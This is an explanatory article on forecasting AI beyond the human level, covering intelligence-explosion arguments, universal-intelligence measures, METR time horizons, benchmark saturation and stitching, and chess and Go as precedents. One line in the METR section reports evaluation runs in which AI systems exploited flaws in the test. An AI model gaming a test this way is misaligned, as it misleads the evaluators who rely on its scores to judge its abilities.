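# Forecasting and planning when intelligence above the human level is poorly understood

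## What is known and unknown about intelligence above the human level

A superintelligence is a system far better than people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has publicly shown one. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s over whether such a system is possible, how soon it would follow the first machines to match people, and what it could do. These questions have become practical because many of the largest AI companies now aim to build systems that match people in all areas within a decade. Governments, firms and the AI companies themselves have to plan for what may come after, without a tested theory of how intelligence is structured above the best human performance.

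Headroom is the gap on a given task between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, since any careful adult already plays it perfectly, while the headroom in drug design is unknown. A ceiling is a level of performance that a system cannot pass, whether the limit comes from physics, mathematics, missing data or the rules of the game. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Proposed lengths range from minutes to decades.

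### What "human level" means

"Human level" can refer to the median person, the best expert or a large organisation, and these differ widely in ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the low end of this range, as a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. It places superintelligence beyond the high end, as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually everything people do. This definition excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which surpass people only at Go and at predicting protein structures, respectively. As an illustration, the report imagines tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less.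 The comparison needs a fixed date because people perform better with better tools, so human level keeps moving. Without one, it could be argued that people can do whatever a superintelligence can, since they could build one and use it.

Chalmers's philosophical analysis *The Singularity* (2010) defines levels of machine intelligence by comparison with individuals. Human-level AI is measured against the average person, and the next level against the most intelligent person. Superintelligence must exceed the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The scale doesn't include firms or research fields, though a company already does things that none of its employees could do alone. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* counts corporations as superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense. A machine could therefore outdo every individual chemist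 and still fall short of a pharmaceutical company, and a forecast of "human-level AI" that doesn't specify the comparison can be right on one reading and wrong on another.

Intelligence may also not fit on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any way of reducing that ability to one number is arbitrary. Present AI fits this view, since it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be uneven too, already surpassing people at many tasks when it reaches the human median on the rest.

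### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the thinking about takeoff goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good.

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
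4. Those machines would design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* also quotes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings tend to omit this condition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his argument doesn't depend on when the first one is built.

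The argument depends most on step 4, which Chalmers reformulated as an induction. The first machine more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount δ. If each machine in turn creates a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, and if enough gains of δ add up to superintelligence, then superintelligence follows unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention interrupts the sequence. The first condition depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

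An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent one, could fail to happen for several reasons. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may be no better at design. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain produces a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would then never stop, but they would total only about 21%.

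Chalmers partly defends the thesis by arguing that it might only need to hold for a hundred or so generations in one family of systems. The argument also works with a specific capacity, such as programming, instead of a single quantity called "intelligence", as long as that capacity helps in building systems with more of it. Programming ability would then explode, along with whatever traits correlate with it. Which traits those are is an open question, though Chalmers finds the link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

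In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth assumption, which requires gains to keep compounding over several orders of magnitude. He objects that good ideas get harder to find in most fields. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, and the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Genewein and colleagues respond to the semiconductor figure that a developer could run about eighteen times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks, whereas training people takes years. This would speed up only the thinking, since artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips.

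Thorstad seems right that Good claimed too much when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But whether an explosion is unlikely depends on whether the research effort that AI adds grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Genewein and colleagues concede that this difference is hard to measure at the start, when forecasters would most like to know it.

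### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Good did not specify how the later machines would be better. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present organisation across many general domains. Bostrom's example is an Earth with a million times as many people, where 700,000 people with Newton's talent would be alive at once if one person in ten billion had it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind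 and vastly smarter in kind, as people are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants.

Speed is the easiest difference to reason about. It changes how long thinking takes but not its content, so a forecaster can start with the time a known person needs for a task and divide it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet: someone ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The division stops working when the task has to wait for the outside world, such as for a cell culture to grow. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence.

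Collective intelligence is less clearly defined but has far more evidence behind it, since every firm, university and country is an example. Some of that evidence is discouraging for the planet of 700,000 Newtons. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science organises attention, while another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The count was informal and cannot show which explanation is right, but under either one, each extra Newton would add much less than the original did.

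Differences in the quality of intelligence are the hardest to reason about. Bostrom admits that the notion is murky and that nobody has experience of any variation above the top of the human range. The illustrations are therefore all of missing abilities, as in animals without complex language or people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum a simple tune but are otherwise normal in most respects. These cases make it believable that there are talents no human has, some perhaps as valuable as language, but they don't show what those talents are. It is also unknown what multiplying quality by ten would mean. This makes planning difficult, because quality may matter most. Bostrom expects that some problems would defeat any number of ordinary minds because their parts are too interdependent to solve or check one at a time.

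### Digital advantages and four pathways

One machine could combine all three forms, because digital hardware has properties that brains lack. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of AI that grow with computing power. AI can read and produce information faster (current models read several books in seconds). It can also process information faster internally, through quicker steps or more steps in parallel. It can have a much larger working memory and memorise much more. It can move from one computer to another, and its operators can copy it exactly, memories included. Copies can then share what they learn at high bandwidth, including the raw adjustments that training makes to a network.

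Most of these bear on speed or on collectives. Perhaps only the larger working memory bears directly on quality. Bostrom suggests that it might let a mind immediately grasp relationships that people have to work out step by step. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, cited by Genewein and colleagues, even sees a possible disadvantage in high bandwidth. People communicate so slowly that they have to form deep abstractions, and a machine without that constraint may never need to.

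From AGI to superintelligence the DeepMind report describes four pathways, which could run in parallel and reinforce one another.

| Pathway | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling compute, models and data | Developers train larger models on more data and run more copies | How added scale turns into capability: smoothly, in jumps or with diminishing returns |
| Algorithmic paradigm shift | Researchers find a method very different from today's large pretrained networks | When a breakthrough comes, and what bottlenecks the new method brings |
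| Group agency | Many AGI systems form organisations or markets that outperform any member | How abilities emerge in large multi-agent systems, which science understands poorly |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces its successors | Whether progress explodes or tapers out; no precedent exists to fit a model to |

Only scaling has past data to forecast from. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly improvements in hardware (1.5 times), spending (2.5) and algorithms (3) and round down to a tenfold growth in effective compute each year. This forecasts the amount of computation much better than it forecasts what systems will be able to do with it. They think scale might still bring a step change even if no single system ever became smarter than a person, because millions or billions of fast copies could run at once. As with Bostrom's crowded planet, it is uncertain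 how much each additional mind would contribute.

### Why the evidence is thin

These uncertainties come from a shortage of cases. People are the only general intelligence that anyone has studied at length, and their brains are nearly identical to one another compared with the brains of other animals. The width of the human range of ability is disputed. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds. It contrasts this with the time machines have needed to cross the gap, such as the roughly forty years chess programs took to climb from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. AI Impacts acknowledges that board games may be unusual. The dispute concerns only the human range and the levels below it. Nobody has observed a general system far above people, so the levels above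 remain unknown on either view.

Forecasters have only indirect evidence about intelligence above the human level. They can extrapolate from trends such as the growth of effective compute, but superintelligence may look nothing like the extrapolation. They can also use theory to set upper limits. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that earns the highest possible average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, and it does not show how close real machines can get to that ideal. Limits from physics and complexity theory leave much the same question open.

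Lawrence has argued that the world's unpredictability limits how useful intelligence can be. Such a limit narrows a forecast of what greater intelligence could do only if people are already near it. Sotala (2016) replied in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that limits to prediction do not show that people are close to them, and pointed to a forecasting tournament in which the best volunteers beat professional analysts who had access to classified data. The result shows that the professionals had room to improve, but not how much better than the volunteers a forecaster could be.

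People can directly observe performance beyond the best human only in single domains where machines already lead, such as Go. These domains tend to have clear scores and quick feedback, but much of what people hope or fear from superintelligence has neither.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading AI systems are very strong but still very uneven. Genewein and colleagues note that systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Sumner (2026) described AI translating a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and OpenAI (2026) reported AI runs that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the price of reaching a fixed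 benchmark score has fallen about thirteenfold a year. But Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are not general enough to count as AGI, and they name continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weak points.

A forecaster has to ask how far above people AI can go and on which tasks, how fast it could get there, and what effects it would have on the world. Answering the first two questions does not answer the third. Genewein and colleagues set out the known limits on any superintelligence, from the speed of light to the halting problem, but acknowledge that these limits do not show whether one could cure ageing.

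## Choosing a measure that still works above the human level

Anyone who forecasts how far above people AI could go needs a quantity to forecast. Choosing one raises two separate problems: order (which of two systems is more intelligent) and scale (by how much). A list of finishers in a race gives their order but not the time between them. Claims about takeoff need both. For example, "AI progress is speeding up" is a claim about the size of the gaps between systems, so two forecasters who agree on every ranking can still disagree about it.

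### Ranking systems across all tasks

The broadest attempt at an order counts every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an agent that chooses actions and an environment that answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this format. Their score adds up an agent's rewards over all environments:

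Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, where π is a rule that turns everything the agent has seen so far into its next action.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
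- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count most.

Even V requires a choice about how much early reward counts relative to later reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 per round from the start with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000, so the ranking depends on when the counting stops. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment determines how much early success is worth.

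AIXI, the ideal agent, has the highest possible score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), updates these weights as observations arrive, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI scores highest only on the weighted average, not in every environment. AIXI's score sets a maximum that does not depend on human performance, which a measure needs if it is to work above the human level.

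Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure exactly. It is a sum of infinitely many terms, and no general method finds the shortest program for an environment, since that would require knowing which shorter programs ever finish running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as only asymptotically computable, meaning that approximations approach the true value given unlimited computation, but no general method can confirm that they have reached it.

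The score also depends on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure K in bits. Suppose agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in a chess environment and 0.2 in a navigation environment, while agent B expects the reverse. On one machine the shortest programs take 3 bits for chess and 5 for navigation. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, so A scores about 0.119 and B about 0.053. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, B leads by the same margin. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters to the ranking. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed-length translator program, so theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit, though Genewein and colleagues allow that it may matter in practice.

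The preference for simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection matters in practice because a program that simulates a hospital would be so long that the hospital would contribute almost nothing to the total. The Legg-Hutter score shows that an ordering of intelligence extending far above the human level makes mathematical sense, but the score cannot rank two actual systems.

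### Efficiency, and the objection that there is no ladder

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Ord (2026) summarises this view in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, saying that the right quantity to measure is capability per unit of input, where inputs can include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. By this measure, a program that needs ten million games to reach a strong player's level at chess is less intelligent than the player, who needed a few thousand.

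The Legg-Hutter score already contains part of this idea. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who knows little but learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, and they define intelligence as the ability to adapt as fast as the problem allows. Because V counts reward from the first round, a slow learner loses points while it learns. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues say AIXI should be compared to a training algorithm, not a finished model.

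A forecaster may need to measure capability and learning efficiency separately. A drug company that wants to know whether a system can replace its chemists cares about the drugs it produces, however inefficient its training was. Efficiency matters more for predicting how a system will handle a problem unlike anything in its training. Such problems should become more common above the human level, where there are no human examples to learn from, so Chollet's measure of efficiency deserves more attention there than most forecasts give it.

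In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities that can't be ranked in a single order, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also argues that every engineering design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialised ones. No single machine beats an average person at every physical feat, even though machines as a class do.

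The premise is right, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also argues, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights, so nobody has to agree on the weights. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as superhuman performance on virtually all tasks, which requires little more than this kind of comparison. Because the definition says "virtually", someone who cared only about the few remaining tasks could still rank people higher. The trade-off argument also uses the wrong comparison. A superintelligence only has to outperform people, and it could do that while losing at chess to a dedicated chess engine, which it could also run as a tool.

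Kelly's objection applies fully to the uneven systems of 2026. No one can say whether such a system is "more intelligent than an expert" until someone decides how much each task counts. A planner can learn more from a list of scores by task than from their average.

### Deciding how far apart two systems are

Even complete agreement on the order would leave the scale open. Chess shows this clearly, because players agree on who is better and have a standard number for it, the Elo rating. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player has odds of 10 to 1. In general the odds are 10^(d/400), where d is the gap in points. Leaving draws aside, this gives:

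| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A program that gains 400 Elo points every decade makes linear progress in Elo and exponential progress in odds against a fixed opponent. Its chance of winning rises by about 41 percentage points in the first decade, 8 in the second and 1 in the third, which looks like diminishing returns even though all three columns describe the same games. Chess programs climbed from 1300 to 2800 in roughly forty years, or about 37 points a year. Their odds against a fixed opponent grew by some 24% a year, and about 5,600-fold in total.

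Ord traces the ambiguity to the mathematics behind Elo ratings. The underlying model gives each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, with constants chosen to match an older ranking system. Papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere may therefore be contrasting two scales. The same problem affects overall measures of AI, where there is even less agreement about which scale is natural.

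Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. If strength grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so Elo and odds always agree on whether progress goes to infinity. Ord calls two measures similar when they agree in this way, and uses the idea to study which kinds of growth are possible. Odds and percentages are not similar, because the odds become infinite when the chance of winning reaches 100%, even though nothing unusual has happened to the player.

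The mean time between failures, a measure engineers use, behaves like the odds. If a machine that does one-hour jobs fails at one job in ten, it averages ten hours between failures. If it fails at one in a hundred, it averages a hundred hours, and if it never fails, the figure is infinite. Over the same range, its reliability goes from 90% to 99% to 100%. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists needed decades to establish that the choice of coordinates caused the infinity.

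### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of AI progress has this property. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task.
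2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success. An 80% horizon works the same way.

A two-hour horizon means that a system has an average success rate of about 50% on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The human comparison is a competent newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, rather than the best expert.

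The measure is especially useful because it puts very different systems on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about two seconds for GPT-2, 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

Ord argues that the horizon could in principle go to infinity without an intelligence explosion. An infinite horizon would mean that the system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing. A forecast in which the horizon "goes vertical" on some date therefore partly reflects the choice of measure.

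Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An apparent burst of progress could come from systems passing through a range where difficulty barely rises.

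### How tests run out

Most tests stop separating the best systems long before any system gets a perfect score, a problem researchers call saturation. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Lee notes that leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range too narrow to separate them.

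The time horizon saturates differently. Its estimate keeps rising but becomes far more uncertain, because fitting the curve requires failures on long tasks to show where success drops off. The longest tasks in the suite that METR used until the autumn of 2026 took people about 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, found it very hard to tell capability levels apart in that range.

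Several weaknesses add up near the top of the range:

- METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. Even in the middle of the range the data were thin. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025.
- The shape of the curve affects the answer. METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.
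- The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on hard tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged. A system can improve and get a worse score.
- Rule-breaking muddies the count. METR (2026) could not give a firm horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the figure depended heavily on how evaluators treated runs that exploited flaws in the test.

The trend has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a bigger suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A planner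 can put some trust in the estimate that horizons double every few months, but much less in a specific horizon such as twelve hours.

When a test saturates, planners can no longer use it to rule capabilities out. Failing a test shows that a system probably can't do the thing tested, at least with the tools and effort the testers gave it, but passing sets only a lower bound on its ability. Safety decisions often rest on the upper bound, because developers justify a release by arguing that the model cannot yet do something dangerous. When Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the relevant tests, Anthropic asked sixteen of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of a junior colleague. They said it could not, which is evidence, but it is the opinion of the developer's own staff.

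Longer tasks can postpone the problem. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs METR at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt one. METR nevertheless added much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra now manage tasks that take people about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also covers work with no checkable answer. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI systems were useful, and the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and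 colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The time horizon measures a task by how long people take to complete it, so it cannot assign a length to a task that no person or team can complete. It can track AI up to the best human performance on long projects, but not beyond, and spending more money on measurement would not remove this limit.

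### Stitching benchmarks together

Every test covers only part of the range of ability, so forecasters would like to join old tests to new ones. Ho and colleagues proposed a method for this, called benchmark stitching, in 2025, and Genewein and colleagues recommend it for extrapolating capabilities. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

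1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Most models have taken only a few of them, but the sets must overlap.
2. Give each model an unknown capability C and each benchmark an unknown difficulty D, plus a slope a for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones.
3. Assume that the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
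4. Find the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores together.
5. Fix the zero and the unit by convention, for instance by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one. A new model scores 88% on the medium benchmark and 50% on a hard one. If all slopes equal 1, a score of 88% means that capability exceeds difficulty by about 2, and a score of 50% means that they are equal. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, the old model's capability and the medium benchmark's difficulty are both about 2, and the new model's capability and the hard benchmark's difficulty are both about 4. The medium benchmark is the only one both models took, but the method also predicts that the new model would score about 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model about 12% on the hard one. Testers can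 check whether these predictions are wrong by running the two missing tests.

Suppose a third model answers every question correctly. A capability of 9 predicts 99.3% on the hard benchmark, and a capability of 14 predicts 99.995%. On a hundred questions, both are practically the same as a perfect score. The fit keeps improving slightly however high C goes, so the data show only that the model is somewhere above the hardest items. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by adding an assumption about plausible values, but the estimate then comes from that assumption.

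The formula in step 3 has the same form as the one behind Elo, with a test question in place of the second player. Elo ratings kept working after chess programs passed the world champion because the programs could play each other, so their opponents improved along with them, whereas the difficulty of a test question is fixed.

Stitching has two other limits. First, it assumes a single underlying ability. This assumption fails when capabilities are uneven, so two models with the same C can differ widely in what they can do. Second, the unit of C is a convention, because another curve in step 3 could fit about as well and stretch some parts of the scale. An upward bend in C over time is therefore not by itself evidence that progress is accelerating.

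Such indexes are also easy to extrapolate beyond the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from one index of benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap is expected, because METR warns that its tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This finding is more serious, because a difference in growth would affect a forecast far more than a difference in level, though four months is a short period.

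### A rule for choosing, and signs of failure

A reasonable rule is to choose a measure that would change the decision if it moved, and that can still register improvement beyond the best system. METR (2026) roughly followed this rule when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and its five tasks included a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such a competition has no human-made answer key, and the best time can keep falling after machines overtake people.

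Other measures that can still show progress above the human level include matches between systems, the cost of reaching a fixed result, and unsolved problems whose solutions are easy to check. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, is another, though it is only loosely linked to practical abilities. Where possible, planners should use a scale they already care about, such as months saved or money spent, so that "twice as much" has a meaning outside the test. They should not change a plan because of a claimed acceleration that appears in only one of several equally natural units.

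A measure has probably stopped informing when any of these things happens:

- The leading systems differ by less than the error rate of the questions.
- The uncertainty interval widens with each new system, or one added task changes the result by half.
- The ranking of the leading systems flips under another reasonable weighting, curve or rule for counting disallowed runs.
- Scores keep rising while results in the work they are meant to represent do not.
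- No result that the next system could plausibly get would lead the planner to act differently.

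## Learning from fields where machines already surpass people

A forecaster with a suitable measure still needs cases to apply it to. So far, the only cases are single fields where machines have surpassed the best individuals. For each field, it helps to ask how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best person, how far above the best person they went, whether progress flattened, and whether people could acquire the machines' knowledge.

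Fields where machines already surpass people are a biased sample, because all of them had room for improvement beyond the best human performance. Noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, could never be included. We therefore can't conclude from these fields that such headroom is common, but we can learn how large it gets and how quickly machines use it.

### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at an Elo rating of about 800, which is a beginner's level, though the evidence for this is poor. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show who is stronger overall. Rybka became the first engine rated higher than any person when it reached 2902 in 2006, so crossing the human range took about 49 years.

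Chess engines kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. By July 2020 the best engine was rated 3558, 676 points above the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Leaving draws aside, a gap of that size means odds of about 49 to 1 in the engine's favor. The exact figure is uncertain because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other. Ratings rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006 and by about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020, so the trend did not change noticeably when engines passed the level of the best human player.

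It is harder to say whether progress has flattened since, because the top engines draw so many games. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) choose the openings, and each engine plays both sides of them. The African Chess Confederation explains that these openings must heavily favour one side, or the games would not separate the engines. Even so, 52 of the 100 games in the 2024 final were draws, according to the blog My TCEC Experience (2024). The blog's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) and *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) report 47 and 43 draws in the next two finals.

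The leading chess engine, Stockfish, won the April 2026 TCEC final by 59 points to 41, a lead of about 60 Elo points. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists similar results for the six previous finals, in which the loser scored between 41.5 and 48 points. A stable gap between two engines doesn't show whether both are still improving. The many draws could mean that the engines are close to perfect play, or that they have the same blind spots and so don't punish each other's mistakes.

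### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People have a better chance of checking a superhuman system's work if they can learn what it knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn what AlphaZero knows. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

1. They searched the network's internal activity for directions that went with a particular plan over several moves. Each direction was a candidate concept.
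2. They kept the concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games reflected better than human games did.
3. Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts.
4. The grandmasters studied the moves that AlphaZero had calculated for the same puzzles.
5. They tried a new set of puzzles on the same concepts.

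All four improved. Converted from percentages into puzzles, the results were:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 7 |

The total rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move, which made a queen sacrifice work four moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but found AlphaZero's plan in two of the four later puzzles on that concept. Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, was not conveyed. A grandmaster who had found the right move in one of the early puzzles failed to find the right move in a later one.

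Eleven extra puzzles are encouraging but weak evidence. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and some grandmasters mentioned its move in their notes but then played another. The filter in step 2 matters more for forecasting. The researchers had already discarded whatever another AI system couldn't learn, so the study shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not how much.

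Chess players have learned from engines but have not closed the gap with them. The highest human rating on record was 2851 when the engine Rybka passed it in 2006. By 2020 the record had risen 31 points, to 2882, while engines had gained about 650 points.

### Go, and programs that lose to bad players

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs were beating beginners by 1987. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, considered by many the strongest player in the world, by 4–1 (vazquez nunez). In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Crossing the human range therefore took more than 30 years, but programs then improved much faster than they had in chess. In October 2017 a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, a gain of about 360 Elo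 points in five months.

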